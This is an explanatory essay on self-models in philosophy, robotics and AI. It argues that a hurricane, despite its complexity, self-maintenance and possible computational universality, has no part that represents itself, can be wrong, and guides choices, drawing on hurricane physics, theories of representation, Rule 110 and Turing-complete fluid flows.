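# Why a hurricane has no sense of self, and what it takes to use a self-model in decisions

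## What a self-model is and what it means to use one

A self-model is a part or state of a system that represents the system itself, such as its body, position, abilities, knowledge or future. Philosophers, roboticists and AI researchers use the idea to distinguish systems whose self-models help determine what they do from systems that only behave in complicated ways.

A hurricane and a sailor can both turn north. The hurricane turns because the large-scale winds around it push it that way. The sailor turns because she has looked at the waves ahead and judged that her boat cannot take them. On a chart the two tracks might look alike, but hers depends on a judgement about her own boat, and the judgement could be mistaken. Had a surveyor persuaded her the week before that the hull was sound, rightly or wrongly, she would have held her course, in the same boat on the same sea. Nothing in the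 hurricane seems to play the part of that judgement. (The sailor and her boat count here as one system, so what she believes about the hull is a belief about the system itself.)

### The basic terms

Loosely speaking, a system is complex when it has many interacting parts and its behaviour is hard to work out from the individual parts. Rush-hour traffic is an example.

Self-organization is order that arises in a whole from local interactions among its parts, without any part collecting information about the whole to direct the others. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby coined the modern term "self-organizing system" in 1947, according to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019). In *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (2010), the philosopher Jenann Ismael gives the example of a laser. Excited atoms in a ruby crystal at first emit unrelated trains of light waves. These waves grow as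 they hit other excited atoms, and once they are strong enough, the atoms begin to oscillate in step, with no atom coordinating them. Ismael also counts turbulent fluids, traffic systems and market economies as examples, but notes that the term has no generally accepted definition.

A dissipative structure is a pattern that lasts only while energy flows through it. A candle flame keeps its shape for an hour while fresh wax vapour and air pass through it, and it vanishes when the wax runs out.

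All three terms fit a hurricane, and they can fit a thing that has nothing inside it standing for the thing itself. The other terms involve standing for something. A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, as a mark on a ship's chart stands for a reef. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) start from roughly this idea in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. They allow the "something else" to be another internal state, or a thing that does not exist, such as a unicorn.

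A world model is a part or state of a system that represents its surroundings and how they change, such as a rat's memory of a maze. A self-model represents the system itself. It can be very small, such as a robot's stored figure for the length of its own arm.

Papers differ on where to draw the boundary between a self-model and a world model. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes ways to evaluate AI agents built on language models, treats the self-model as the component of the agent's world model that holds its capabilities, the limits of its knowledge and its uncertainty. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) goes further and requires an intelligent system to have a model of the world that includes itself. It argues that the system is part of its own local universe, so a general enough model of that universe must include the system's state, its memory and its future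 changes of mind, and therefore models of its own models. This argument is hard to fault for a complete model, but real models are partial. A tide table, for example, can predict the water level well without representing any boats. It is better to keep the two terms separate, because some systems have a good model of the world and none of themselves.

### Why correlation is not enough

In one familiar sense, one thing represents another whenever the two vary together. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, an encyclopedia article, gives the usual examples: the rings in a tree stump represent the tree's age, and smoke means fire. Baker and colleagues treat this as the most permissive of three ways scientists talk about representation. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents her level of excitement, and any layer of a neural network represents the network's input. They do not think this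 usage is a mistake, since it lets machine-learning researchers study the mathematical properties of internal states without first settling what a representation is.

On one definition, A carries information about B whenever A varies with B across some range of circumstances. This is too broad to identify self-models, because every system would have one. The air pressure at the centre of a hurricane varies with the speed of the winds around it, so the pressure would be a self-model of the storm. Ismael points out that, on this definition, information about a system's collective state is trivially present in any system. For example, the configuration of the planets carries perfect information about itself, but nobody who didn't know where the planets are could use that information to find out.

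A model needs a carrier distinct from the thing it stands for. Metzinger (2008) applies this distinction to the brain in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, where a brain state is the physical carrier and its content is what the state is about. The carrier of a self-model is usually inside the system that the model stands for. For example, the nerve activity that stands for an arm is part of the same body as the arm, but it isn't the arm, which is why people can still feel an arm after an amputation.

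That case also shows the other thing missing from mere correlation, the possibility of error. The philosopher Fred Dretske built the best-known theory of content out of information, and his early version ran straight into the difficulty. As *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* sets it out, a state R carries information about another state S when, given certain background conditions,

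P(S | R) = 1, while P(S) < 1 on the background conditions alone.

In words, R makes S certain, and S was not certain already. But if R makes S certain, R never occurs without S, so R can never be wrong about S. A second problem was that one state in nature hardly ever guarantees another. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) accepts that information can never be wrong, and distinguishes it from representation, which may be false. In these terms, a liar misrepresents the world instead of giving false information.

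Sober, Shapiro and Roche think this gives up on correlation too soon. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, they propose that a belief has a certain content exactly when the belief and the content are positively correlated, and they rightly point out that this allows for error. Positive correlation requires only that P(S | R) > P(S), so R can occur without S, as when a smoke alarm goes off over burnt toast. But this weaker condition again lets in the heart rate, the tree rings and the storm's central pressure. It also leaves unclear what a state stands for. Baker and colleagues describe a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Its activity correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a scrap of texture, and correlation alone gives no reason to pick one. Sober and colleagues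 use natural selection to help decide between such contents, which already goes beyond correlation.

One family of theories appeals to biological function and holds that a state is wrong when it fails to match what it has the function of matching. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* traces these theories to work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s. Another approach looks at what the state does inside the system. Baker and colleagues illustrate the need for this with prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. Someone who has just put them on reaches to the left for a cup that is on the right. Her visual system carries exactly as much information about the cup as before, so no measure of correlation will reveal the mistake. To find it, one has to look at how that information guides her hand.

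### Complexity, self-models and experience

Three questions about a system are easy to confuse: whether it is complex, whether it uses a model of itself, and whether it has experience, meaning that it feels like something to be that system. Answering one does not settle the others.

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that works out the layout of its own body from the results of its movements, then uses that model to choose how to walk. According to Metzinger, it has eight motorized joints, eight sensors for the angles of those joints and two for tilt. A hurricane is far more complex, so if the robot has a self-model and the hurricane has none, the reason can't be that the hurricane is too simple. Ismael argues that all complex systems look the same from close up, since the same stuff obeys the same laws in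 each of them, and that from too far away they all seem just to respond to circumstances. The interesting differences lie in between, in how a system as a whole manages what it does. At this level she distinguishes self-organization from self-governance, in which a system steers by a central model that includes itself.

A self-model is also different from a sense of self, by which philosophers usually mean the experience of being someone. Metzinger links the two closely. He holds that there are no selves, only the experience of being one, and he explains that experience by a self-model in the brain. Yet even he treats awareness as a further step with its own conditions. In his view, parts of the human self-model can be active without being conscious, and the robot's self-model is not conscious at all. The claim about the robot is a judgement, since no test could have shown that the machine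 lacks experience. But the robot does show that engineers can build a self-model, and explain a limp by it, without mentioning experience.

There may also be experience without a sense of self. Metzinger takes seriously the reports of people who describe mystical states in which experience continued but had no centre and belonged to nobody. This evidence is testimony given afterwards by people who once again had a sense of self, so it deserves some caution.

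Researchers who try to assess consciousness in machines distinguish having a self-model from being conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) treats whether a system represents itself differently from how it represents other things as one indicator of consciousness among others, such as the system's control over its own sensory input. On some theories of consciousness, a self-model might be evidence of experience, but a system could have one without the other.

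### Five questions to put to each case

People argue about cases ranging from storms to human beings, and comparing them requires a fixed set of questions. These five questions are working criteria compiled from the literature, and no field has agreed on them as a definition.

1. Does some part or state of the system stand for the system itself?
2. Can that part be wrong about the system?
3. Does evidence correct it?
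4. Does the process that selects the system's actions read it?
5. Does it cover what would happen to the system under each option?

The core of the list comes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. To judge whether a component of a language model represents a property of a sentence, she set three criteria: the component bears information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the component could in principle misrepresent the property. She imagines a model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation assumes that something in the model represents parts of speech and has misrepresented this one. Harding presents her criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than as necessary and sufficient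 conditions. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful, and say there may be no single concept of representation that even they could all accept.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes Harding's requirement that a representation must be capable of error. It argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own, so a list of criteria for diagnosing representations can leave misrepresentation out. That may be fair for parts of speech, but the requirement is needed for self-models. Every system matches itself perfectly, so without the requirement even the planets would pass the test for having a self-model, and the test would be useless.

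A self-model that can be wrong won't necessarily be corrected by evidence. A sailor who hears the hull crack revises her opinion of the boat, but a robot with the wrong arm length written into its memory at the factory may keep missing the shelf forever. Both have self-models, but only the sailor will update hers as the boat changes.

A system uses a self-model when it chooses among possible actions by a process that reads the model, so that a change in the model alone would change the choice. The surveyor's false report about the hull was such a change. To test whether a system uses its self-model, we can alter the model, leave the system's body and surroundings as they are, and see whether its choices shift. Neuroscientists already test representations of the outside world this way. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which interfering with a region of a monkey's brain that carries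 information about motion changed the monkey's decisions about which way a field of dots was moving. They also warn that the method is hard to apply to brains, since stimulating or silencing tissue tends to affect whole regions at once.

Actual use is a stricter standard than some papers apply. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* counts a record as part of an agent's model if the agent *can* use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. But a system can contain relevant, easily read information that has no effect on anything it does. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) therefore requires separate evidence that a predictive self-model exists and that it influences later action. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which a very small neural network could use its own action to predict its next observation without holding that action in any state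 that a simple readout could find. The paper requires a self-representation to be causal, readable and persistent, so this network would not have one by its criteria. So a system can use information about itself without having a distinct part that represents it, which is why the list covers both.

To choose between options, a system has to consider what might happen under each. *Business World Model* (2026) describes a world model as something an agent uses to dry-run scenarios before choosing a course of action. Metzinger calls such representations simulations because they represent what is merely possible. When a system uses a self-model this way, the scenarios have to include the system itself. A sailor deciding between her present course and the northern one has to picture her boat among the waves on each course and compare the results. If she pictured only the waves, however accurately,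 she would not learn whether she will capsize.

Many everyday devices meet most of the conditions on the list. A laptop keeps an estimate of its own battery charge, which measurements of the battery correct. The software that shuts the machine down when the charge is low uses this estimate, so a false reading of two per cent will shut down a fully charged laptop. But the laptop has no representation of what would happen if it stayed on. It follows a rule that ties a number to an action, and the engineer who wrote the rule thought through the consequences.

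## The hurricane, which maintains itself without modelling itself

Some hurricanes keep themselves going for a long time, though nobody designed them. Judt (2017) reports in *How strong can a hurricane get?* that Hurricane Irma held winds of at least 157 miles an hour for more than 60 hours in a row, longer than any earlier Atlantic hurricane on record. Hurricanes also grow, level off at a certain strength, cross oceans and replace their inner walls. These behaviours have direct physical causes, even though they can look purposeful.

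### The heat engine

A hurricane is a rotating storm over a warm ocean with winds of at least 33 metres a second (74 miles an hour). In *Tropical Cyclones*, the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel (2003) treats a mature hurricane as a heat engine, a system that takes in heat at a high temperature, gives off some of it at a low temperature and turns the rest into motion. The heat comes from the sea. The tropical sea is usually within 1°C of the air just above it (Emanuel, 1991, *The Theory of Hurricanes*), but that air is not saturated with water vapour, so seawater evaporates into it, carrying heat from the sea to the air.

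Emanuel (2006), in *Hurricanes*, describes the cycle in four steps:

1. Air spirals in over the sea towards the low pressure at the storm's centre. It expands as the pressure falls, but heat from the sea keeps its temperature nearly constant, and evaporation loads it with moisture. It also circles faster as it nears the centre, like a skater pulling in her arms.
2. Somewhere between 5 and 100 kilometres from the centre, the air turns sharply upwards in the eyewall, a ring of towering clouds around the calm eye. It expands and cools as it climbs, and its vapour condenses.
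3. Near the tropopause, the boundary with the stratosphere some 15 kilometres up, the air flows outwards and loses heat to space as infrared radiation.
4. Far from the centre it sinks again, and the rising pressure compresses and warms it.

Real storms only approximate this loop, because the air leaving the top mixes into other weather systems.

Heat flowing out of the ocean powers a hurricane. Emanuel and Sobel, in *Tropical Cyclone Theory*, call the common belief that condensing vapour powers the storm a misconception, since condensation only converts energy that the air has already picked up from the sea. Emanuel compares this belief to explaining the rise of a lift by the fall of its counterweight, when a motor drives them both. Land gives up far too little heat to replace the ocean's, so virtually all hurricanes die out when they move ashore.

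A hurricane's work goes into its own winds, whereas a textbook engine drives something outside itself. Friction, mostly in the air close to the sea surface, turns the winds' motion back into heat. Emanuel estimates that the average tropical cyclone loses about 3 trillion watts this way, as much as the United States used in electrical power in 2000.

The winds also add to the hurricane's heat supply by making more seawater evaporate, and the extra heat strengthens the winds. This is the main feedback that lets hurricanes develop, but it always needs an earlier disturbance to start it, such as a wave in the winds moving west from Africa. In computer simulations, a disturbance that is too weak dies away. How a disturbance becomes a hurricane is still largely unexplained, according to Emanuel and Sobel.

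### Why the winds level off

Friction stops this feedback from raising the winds indefinitely, because friction losses grow faster than the heat supply. Doubling the wind speed roughly doubles the heat the storm draws from the sea, but it multiplies the energy lost to friction by eight.

Emanuel turns this into a formula. Over each square metre of sea, the storm takes in heat at the rate C_k ρ V (k* − k), and friction uses up its motion at the rate C_D ρ V³, where V is the wind speed and ρ is the density of the air. The heat from friction goes back into the engine. An ideal engine working between a warm sea at temperature T_s and a cold outflow at temperature T_o turns the fraction (T_s − T_o)/T_s of its heat into motion. In a steady storm, the motion gained equals the motion lost:

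((T_s − T_o)/T_s) · [C_k ρ V (k* − k) + C_D ρ V³] = C_D ρ V³

Solving for V gives the storm's potential intensity, the highest wind speed that the sea and the atmosphere can sustain:

V² = (C_k/C_D) · ((T_s − T_o)/T_o) · (k* − k)

The symbols mean the following:

- C_k and C_D are plain numbers for how readily heat and momentum pass between air and sea.
- T_s is the temperature of the sea surface and T_o the average temperature at which the outflowing air loses its heat, both in kelvins.
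- k* is the heat content (strictly, the enthalpy) of a kilogram of air touching the sea, which is saturated with vapour at the sea's temperature.
- k is the heat content of a kilogram of the drier air near the surface.

If the sea is at 27°C, or 300 K, and the outflow is at 200 K, the efficiency is one third, which Emanuel reports as typical of the tropics, and the middle term is (300 − 200)/200 = 0.5. Measurements at hurricane wind speeds are poor, so Emanuel sets C_k/C_D to 1. For the last term, a kilogram of saturated air at 27°C holds about 22 grams of vapour. If the air above has a relative humidity of 75 per cent, it holds about 5.5 grams less, and evaporating that much water takes about 13,200 joules. So V² = 1 × 0.5 × 13,200 = 6,600, and V is about 81 metres a second, or 180 miles an hour.

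Judt also gives about 180 miles an hour as the limit for the tropical Atlantic in early September, and Irma peaked at 185. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores both the lower pressure near the eyewall, which raises k*, and the moister air there, which narrows the gap between k* and k. Hurricane Patricia reached 215 miles an hour in 2015, somewhat above its theoretical limit, and meteorologists are still working out how a storm can exceed it. Most hurricanes fall well short of the limit, partly because they stir up cold water and draw in dry air.

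The formula explains the levelling-off without a stored target for wind speed, although the effect resembles regulation. The balance point shifts with the temperatures of the sea and the outflow and with the humidity of the air. Falling pressure raises k*, which strengthens the wind and lowers the pressure further. Above a certain sea temperature, this feedback leaves the equation with no solution, and the balance point disappears. Emanuel calls the storms that might then occur hypercanes. In simulations they need seawater of at least 50°C, which he and his colleagues suggest an asteroid impact could produce.

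### The track and the eyewall

A hurricane's track can look deliberate on a map. The typical storm moves west across the tropics, then turns towards the pole and finally back east. Tang (2024), in *Tropical Cyclones (Hurricanes)*, attributes most of this motion to two causes. One is the surrounding wind, averaged through much of the lower atmosphere, which carries the storm as a river carries an eddy.

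The other is a drift that the storm itself causes. Its rotation carries air towards the pole on its eastern side and towards the equator on its western side. The Earth's spin about the local vertical is stronger nearer the poles, so the displaced air starts to turn relative to the ground, in opposite directions on the two sides. The resulting flow pushes the storm polewards and westwards.

Strong hurricanes also replace their eyewalls. Rainbands outside the eyewall merge into a second ring, the old eyewall weakens, and the new one contracts and takes its place. This takes about 36 hours on average, and a storm can go through it several times. Meteorologists disagree about how the second ring forms. Tang lists four hypotheses, which may all be partly right, and none of them requires the storm to detect that its old eyewall is failing. In one, waves travelling outwards through the storm stall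 at a certain distance and speed up the wind there. In another, small patches of rotating air merge into a ring. The third involves winds near the surface that are too fast for the pressure to hold in a circle, and the fourth involves a pool of cold air under a rainband that lifts the warmer air it runs into.

### Two candidates for a self-model

These explanations don't by themselves show that a hurricane has no self-model. A complete physical account of the sailor who turned north would also consist of forces and chemical reactions, but it would include a brain state that represented the hull and could be wrong about it. To show that a hurricane has no self-model, we have to check its parts and effects for such a state and find none, even if the storm may be said to compute.

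A hurricane's cold wake is the closest thing it has to a memory, because it is a trace of where the storm has been and affects what the storm does next. The winds churn the upper ocean and bring up colder water, which can lower the surface temperature by as much as 5°C. In the northern hemisphere, much of the cooling lies to the right of the track. Emanuel puts the cooling under the storm's core at about 1°C, enough to have a large effect on its strength, and calculates that a local drop of 2.5°C would cut off its supply of heat.

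Lying outside the storm doesn't by itself disqualify the wake as a self-model, since a sailor can use a ship's log to work out where she is. But the wake can't be wrong. A hurricane that crosses a cold patch left by a different hurricane the week before weakens just as it would over an equally cold patch of its own making. A sailor who picked up another ship's log would be misled about her own voyage, but the storm's response involves no error, because the water really is cold and cold water gives off less heat. So the wake carries information about the storm only in the way that tree rings carry information about a tree. It falls short on the first of the five questions, whether anything stands for the system itself, and plainly fails the second, whether that thing can be wrong. It also fails the third, because evidence can't correct something that cannot be mistaken.

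The wake also fails the fourth question, whether the process that selects the system's actions uses the model. Cooling the water changes the storm, but it also takes away the storm's fuel, and a test of use has to change the model alone. There is also no sign of a process that compares actions and selects one, and the wake contains nothing about what would happen to the storm on another course, so it fails the fifth question too.

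The pressure field is a better candidate in one respect, since it is inside the storm. The pressure at sea level reflects the weight of all the air above, so its pattern summarizes much about the whole storm. Differences in pressure also push the air in every part of the storm. But each parcel of air responds only to the difference in pressure across itself, and nothing collects the overall pattern and passes it on. The pressure field is also part of the storm, so nobody could alter it and leave the storm as it was. It fails the first question because it is not a distinct carrier that stands for the storm.

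The pressure field doesn't match the winds everywhere, but these mismatches aren't errors, because neither design nor natural selection has given it the function of reporting on the winds. Above the layer of air closest to the sea, the inward push of the pressure largely balances the outward tendency of air moving in a circle and the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within that layer, as Tang explains, the strongest winds usually blow faster than this balance allows. The mismatch is a net outward force on the air. This force can reduce the mismatch, but it does so by moving the air rather than by correcting a description. The pressure field therefore fails the second and third questions, and it fails the last two for the same reasons as the wake.

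Models of hurricanes exist in forecasting centres and on meteorologists' computers. Emanuel offers a simple one that a personal computer can run in a minute or less. If a forecaster entered the wrong sea temperature, it would change the simulated storm without affecting the one at sea.

### Swapping hurricanes and birds

We can also compare a storm with an animal by asking how much each depends on information about its surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, propose a test that applies to any physical system. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for it to keep existing. To find it, they scramble the correlations between a system and its environment, then compare how well the system lasts with and without the scrambling.

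This requires a measure of how well something lasts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, which they call viability:

viability = −S = Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at the end of the test, and S is the Shannon entropy, which is low when the system is almost certainly in one of a few states and high when it could be in any of many. A bird's atoms can form a dead bird in far more ways than a living one, so a bird that is likely to be alive has low entropy and high viability. The measure is crude, as its inventors admit, because a human being and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep its viability while turning into something else.

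The test starts with a pool of systems, each in its own environment. The scrambled version gives each system an environment chosen at random from the same pool. This breaks every correlation between system and environment, replacing their joint probability p(x, y) with the product p(x)p(y). The value of the information is the viability of the original systems at the end minus the viability of the scrambled ones.

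Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with three thought experiments. Rocks moved to different fields are no more likely to have crumbled after a year, so information has very little value for a rock. Hurricanes moved to other parts of the summertime Caribbean, where the water is still warm and the air above it cool, are in much the same condition after an hour, so the value is low again. Some birds hide food and remember where. If they are moved to random environments, they can't find their stores and more of them die within the year, so the information has high value for them.

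The result fits the view that a hurricane has nothing like a memory, but it depends heavily on the choice of timescale, because it compares a hurricane after an hour with a bird after a year. A fair test would follow the hurricane for several days. An hour is short even for a storm, since Emanuel estimates that hurricanes typically take around 15 hours to change substantially, and a well-fed bird would also survive an hour in a strange forest. Over a year, the swap would make no difference to the hurricanes because all of them would be gone either way.

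The choice of surroundings matters even more. Kolchinsky and Wolpert keep every relocated hurricane over warm water. The pool could instead cover many oceans and seasons, and a storm's position could count as part of its state, as it does for the food-seeking agent in their small computer model. A storm's position would then carry information about where the warm water is, because hurricanes die elsewhere. Scrambling would leave many storms over land or cold sea, where they would soon break up. By the same reasoning that applies to the birds, these hurricanes would have valuable information about their environment, even though they would work exactly as other hurricanes do.

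Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measures depend on the timescale, the starting probabilities and the boundary between system and environment. Other researchers draw that boundary using statistical constructions known as Markov blankets. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making these choices less arbitrary by picking the ones that give the system the highest score. For a hurricane, this would favour the pools of cases in which its position makes it appear to carry a lot of information about its environment.

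Their treatment of error also differs from the one a self-model needs. They count information as mistaken when it lowers viability. In their computer model, an agent starts in the middle of five locations and knows exactly which one holds food. In one version it walks towards the food, and in another it walks away and is more likely to starve. The information in the second version is accurate, but it has negative value because of how the agent acts on it. A hurricane's cold wake might count as mistaken in the same sense, since a swap that moved the storm off its own cold water could help it last longer.

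Even a perfect version of this test could not settle whether a system has a self-model, because it measures information about the environment. The bird remembers where in the forest its food is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that their framework does not address what internal models, if any, a system uses, and they leave measuring the information that parts of a system carry about one another to future work. Such a measure might well give hurricanes a high score. If one storm's winds were paired with another's pressure field, the two would no longer balance, and some storms might fall apart. That would show that the parts of a hurricane have to fit together, as the stones of an arch do.

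## Fluids and cellular automata as universal computers

The pressure field and the cold wake are not self-models, but the storm might have one somewhere less obvious. Its moving air might be performing computations that nobody knows how to interpret. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has made the best-known case for this kind of view.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram treats every process that follows definite rules as a computation. Air follows the laws of physics, so on this view a gust turns one state of the air into the next much as a calculator turns a sum into an answer. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can be regarded as performing a computation of equivalent sophistication. By this principle, a meteorologist's brain is computationally no more sophisticated than a storm, because both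 are above the very low threshold for equivalence.

Stephen Wolfram concludes that there is some truth in the saying "the weather has a mind of its own". In a 2017 interview, reprinted in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, he says that the fluid dynamics of the weather is as sophisticated as something like a brain. He sees this as a computational version of animism, the old belief that spirits like ours drive complex systems in nature.

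The book also tries to answer the objections that real intelligence requires memory or adaptation. For memory, Wolfram points to a fluid that carves a lasting pattern into a solid surface. For adaptation, he points to a fluid flowing around an obstacle, which can be said to adapt by minimizing the energy it dissipates. He is right that memory and adaptation in these senses are common. But a self-model must be able to misrepresent the system it models, and a carved channel can't misrepresent the river, just as a cold wake can't misrepresent the storm, so these examples don't supply a self-model.

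Wolfram does not claim to have proved his principle. In an essay for the book's fifteenth anniversary, he writes that "it might not be true" and that a very simple program might be doing something fundamentally simpler than the fluid dynamics of a hurricane. The best evidence for the principle is that some very simple programs can do far more than you would expect from their rules.

### Rule 110

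Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together by a fixed local rule. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1. Its next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours, as the table in *Complexity Analysis in Cyclic Tag System Emulated by Rule 110* (2013) sets out:

| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
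| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In words, a 0 becomes a 1 if its right-hand neighbour is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 only if both its neighbours are 1s. (The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 110.) A single 1 among endless 0s develops like this:

```
start           1
step 1         11
step 2        111
step 3       1101
step 4      11111
step 5     110001
step 6    1110011
```

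From step 2 to step 3, for example, the middle 1 becomes a 0 because it has a 1 on each side. The outer two 1s stay the same, and the 0 just to the left of the group becomes a 1.

Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right starting row. This ability, called universal computation, is usually defined in terms of the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a description of that machine.

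Cook did not build a Turing machine out of cells directly. He went through a simpler device, the cyclic tag system, which works on a string of 0s and 1s and a short list of additions that it goes through in rotation. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string. If that symbol was a 1, it also adds the current item on the list to the end of the string. *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) gives an example with the list 101, 110, 10 and the starting string 11:

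- The first symbol is 1, so 11 loses it and gains 101, which makes 1101.
- The first symbol is 1 again, so 1101 becomes 101 followed by 110, or 101110.
- Another 1 leads, so the string becomes 01110 followed by 10, or 0111010.
- Now a 0 leads. The system deletes it and adds nothing, which leaves 111010.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that the proof has two parts. Some cyclic tag system can imitate a universal Turing machine, and Rule 110 can imitate a large class of cyclic tag systems that includes such a system. In Cook's construction, small patterns in the row represent the symbols, and collisions between patterns delete and add symbols. The starting row must be arranged with great care and includes repeating patterns that extend forever in both directions.

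The proof therefore shows that for every program there is some starting row from which Rule 110 will run it. It doesn't show that the row with a single 1 computes anything interesting. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt, so no general shortcut can predict everything Rule 110 will do. Wolfram calls the need to work through every step computational irreducibility, and he suspects that it does more than chaos to make weather hard to forecast. Even if he is right, a system can be impossible to predict without containing any predictions itself.

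### Computers made of moving fluid

Fluids can be universal too, at least in mathematics. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) describe a flow that can simulate any Turing machine. Their fluid has no friction and cannot be compressed. The flow is steady, meaning the velocity at each point never changes, although the particles of fluid keep moving.

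They begin by turning everything about the machine at a given moment into a single point in a square. Suppose that a sequence of 0s and 1s, …s₋₂ s₋₁ . s₀ s₁ s₂…, records both the tape and the machine's internal state, with the dot marking the position of the head. The coordinates of the point are

x = Σ 2s₋ᵢ/3ⁱ and y = Σ 2sᵢ₋₁/3ⁱ, summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

If the symbols after the dot are 1, 0, 1 and then all 0s, y is 2/3 + 0 + 2/27 = 20/27. Moving the sequence one place to the left leaves 0, 1 and then all 0s after the dot, so y becomes 3y − 2 = 2/9 and x becomes x/3 + 2/3. Moving the tape stretches part of the square threefold in one direction and squeezes it threefold in the other, which keeps its area the same. Rewriting a symbol shifts a block of points to another part of the square.

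A full step of the machine moves a finite number of rectangles in this way. Cardona and colleagues use a reversible universal machine, one that never reaches the same situation from two different ones, so the rectangles never land on top of one another. The movement can therefore be extended smoothly to a whole disc. Cardona and colleagues then build a flow that passes through the disc repeatedly, so that a particle leaving the disc at the point that represents one situation returns at the point that represents the next. The machine halts if and only if the particle eventually enters a certain region.

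The flow is in a three-dimensional sphere, a closed and curved space. Cardona and colleagues choose how to measure distance within a doughnut-shaped region of it so that the motion obeys the Euler equations, the laws for a fluid without friction. The computation also requires unlimited precision. If the square were a thousand kilometres wide, the 34th symbol after the dot would move the particle's starting point by about a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of a water molecule.

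With friction, the fluid in this first construction runs only a finite number of steps of the program before it effectively stops. Cardona and colleagues calculate that in a fluid of viscosity ν, the flow decays so quickly that a particle never gets farther along its path than it would in time 1/ν without friction.

Later work removed some of these restrictions one at a time:

- Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2021), in *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore*, let the flow change over time, but in a space that may have as many as 10³⁵ dimensions.
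- *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a steady frictionless flow in ordinary three-dimensional space.
- Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, found steady flows that work at any viscosity. They chose motions for which the friction term in the equations is exactly zero, and again they had to alter the geometry of the space.

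A more recent claim comes from mathematics that OpenAI generated with its AI systems and released in October 2026. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), nine related manuscripts in that release deal with a viscous fluid that starts at rest while an outside force stirs it. For any Turing machine and input, a procedure computes a force that carries a marked particle into a fixed region exactly when the machine halts. The procedure chooses a flow first and then calculates the force that would produce it. A computer has checked some of the supporting lemmas but not the main paper, so the result is provisional. According to the manuscripts, it also tolerates no imprecision.

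### From possible computers to actual weather

These theorems prove that some specially prepared flow can compute anything. It is a conjecture that ordinary weather does so, and even if the conjecture were true, it would not follow that ordinary weather computes a model of itself.

Real air consists of constantly jostling molecules and cannot preserve a position to the 34th digit. Dyhr and colleagues acknowledge that this universality is fragile when something disturbs the system. Some evidence also indicates that universality is rarer than Wolfram's principle suggests. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) studies a family of simple formulas often used to illustrate chaos. The paper fixes in advance how to read a computation from a formula's behaviour, and finds that genuinely dynamical universality has measure zero. This means that a formula picked at random from the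 family has zero probability of being universal in this sense, although many of the formulas behave in complicated ways. The result isn't about fluids and depends on the chosen way of reading the output, but it counts against treating complicated behaviour as a sign of universality.

Even if the weather is a universal computer, there is no reason to expect a given storm to be running a program about itself. A laptop is also universal, for practical purposes, and can run a flight simulator, but most laptops are not running one. The mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker, who takes up Wolfram's idea, writes that "a flickering flame can model a human mind", which means that it would do so if it started in the right state. Engineers put programs into laptops, and natural selection shaped the brains of animals, but no comparable process selects starting states for the weather.

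### Reading a program into a storm

Some philosophers have argued that no special starting state is needed. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every program of a certain simple kind. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. A storm is never in exactly the same condition twice, so we can label its conditions over four minutes c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄. If "A" means "c₁ or c₃" and "B" means "c₂ or c₄", the storm has run the program. John Searle made a similar point in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), saying that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation depends on an observer's interpretation.

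If pairing a system's states with a program's were enough to give the system a self-model, a hurricane would have one. Someone could pair the storm's states with those of a program that estimates the storm's wind speed. But the same method would also give the storm, and every rock, a self-model that was wildly wrong.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a program determines what would happen from other states and with other inputs, as well as what happens in one run. Putnam's definitions cover only the four conditions that actually occurred, not what would have followed if the storm had been slightly different in the second minute. So Chalmers requires the causal structure to hold in the cases that didn't happen as well as the one that did. He admits that, for programs without inputs, any object with a reliable clock and a dial could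 still meet this requirement. He therefore also requires the separate parts of the program's state to match separate parts of the object, which must affect one another as the program specifies.

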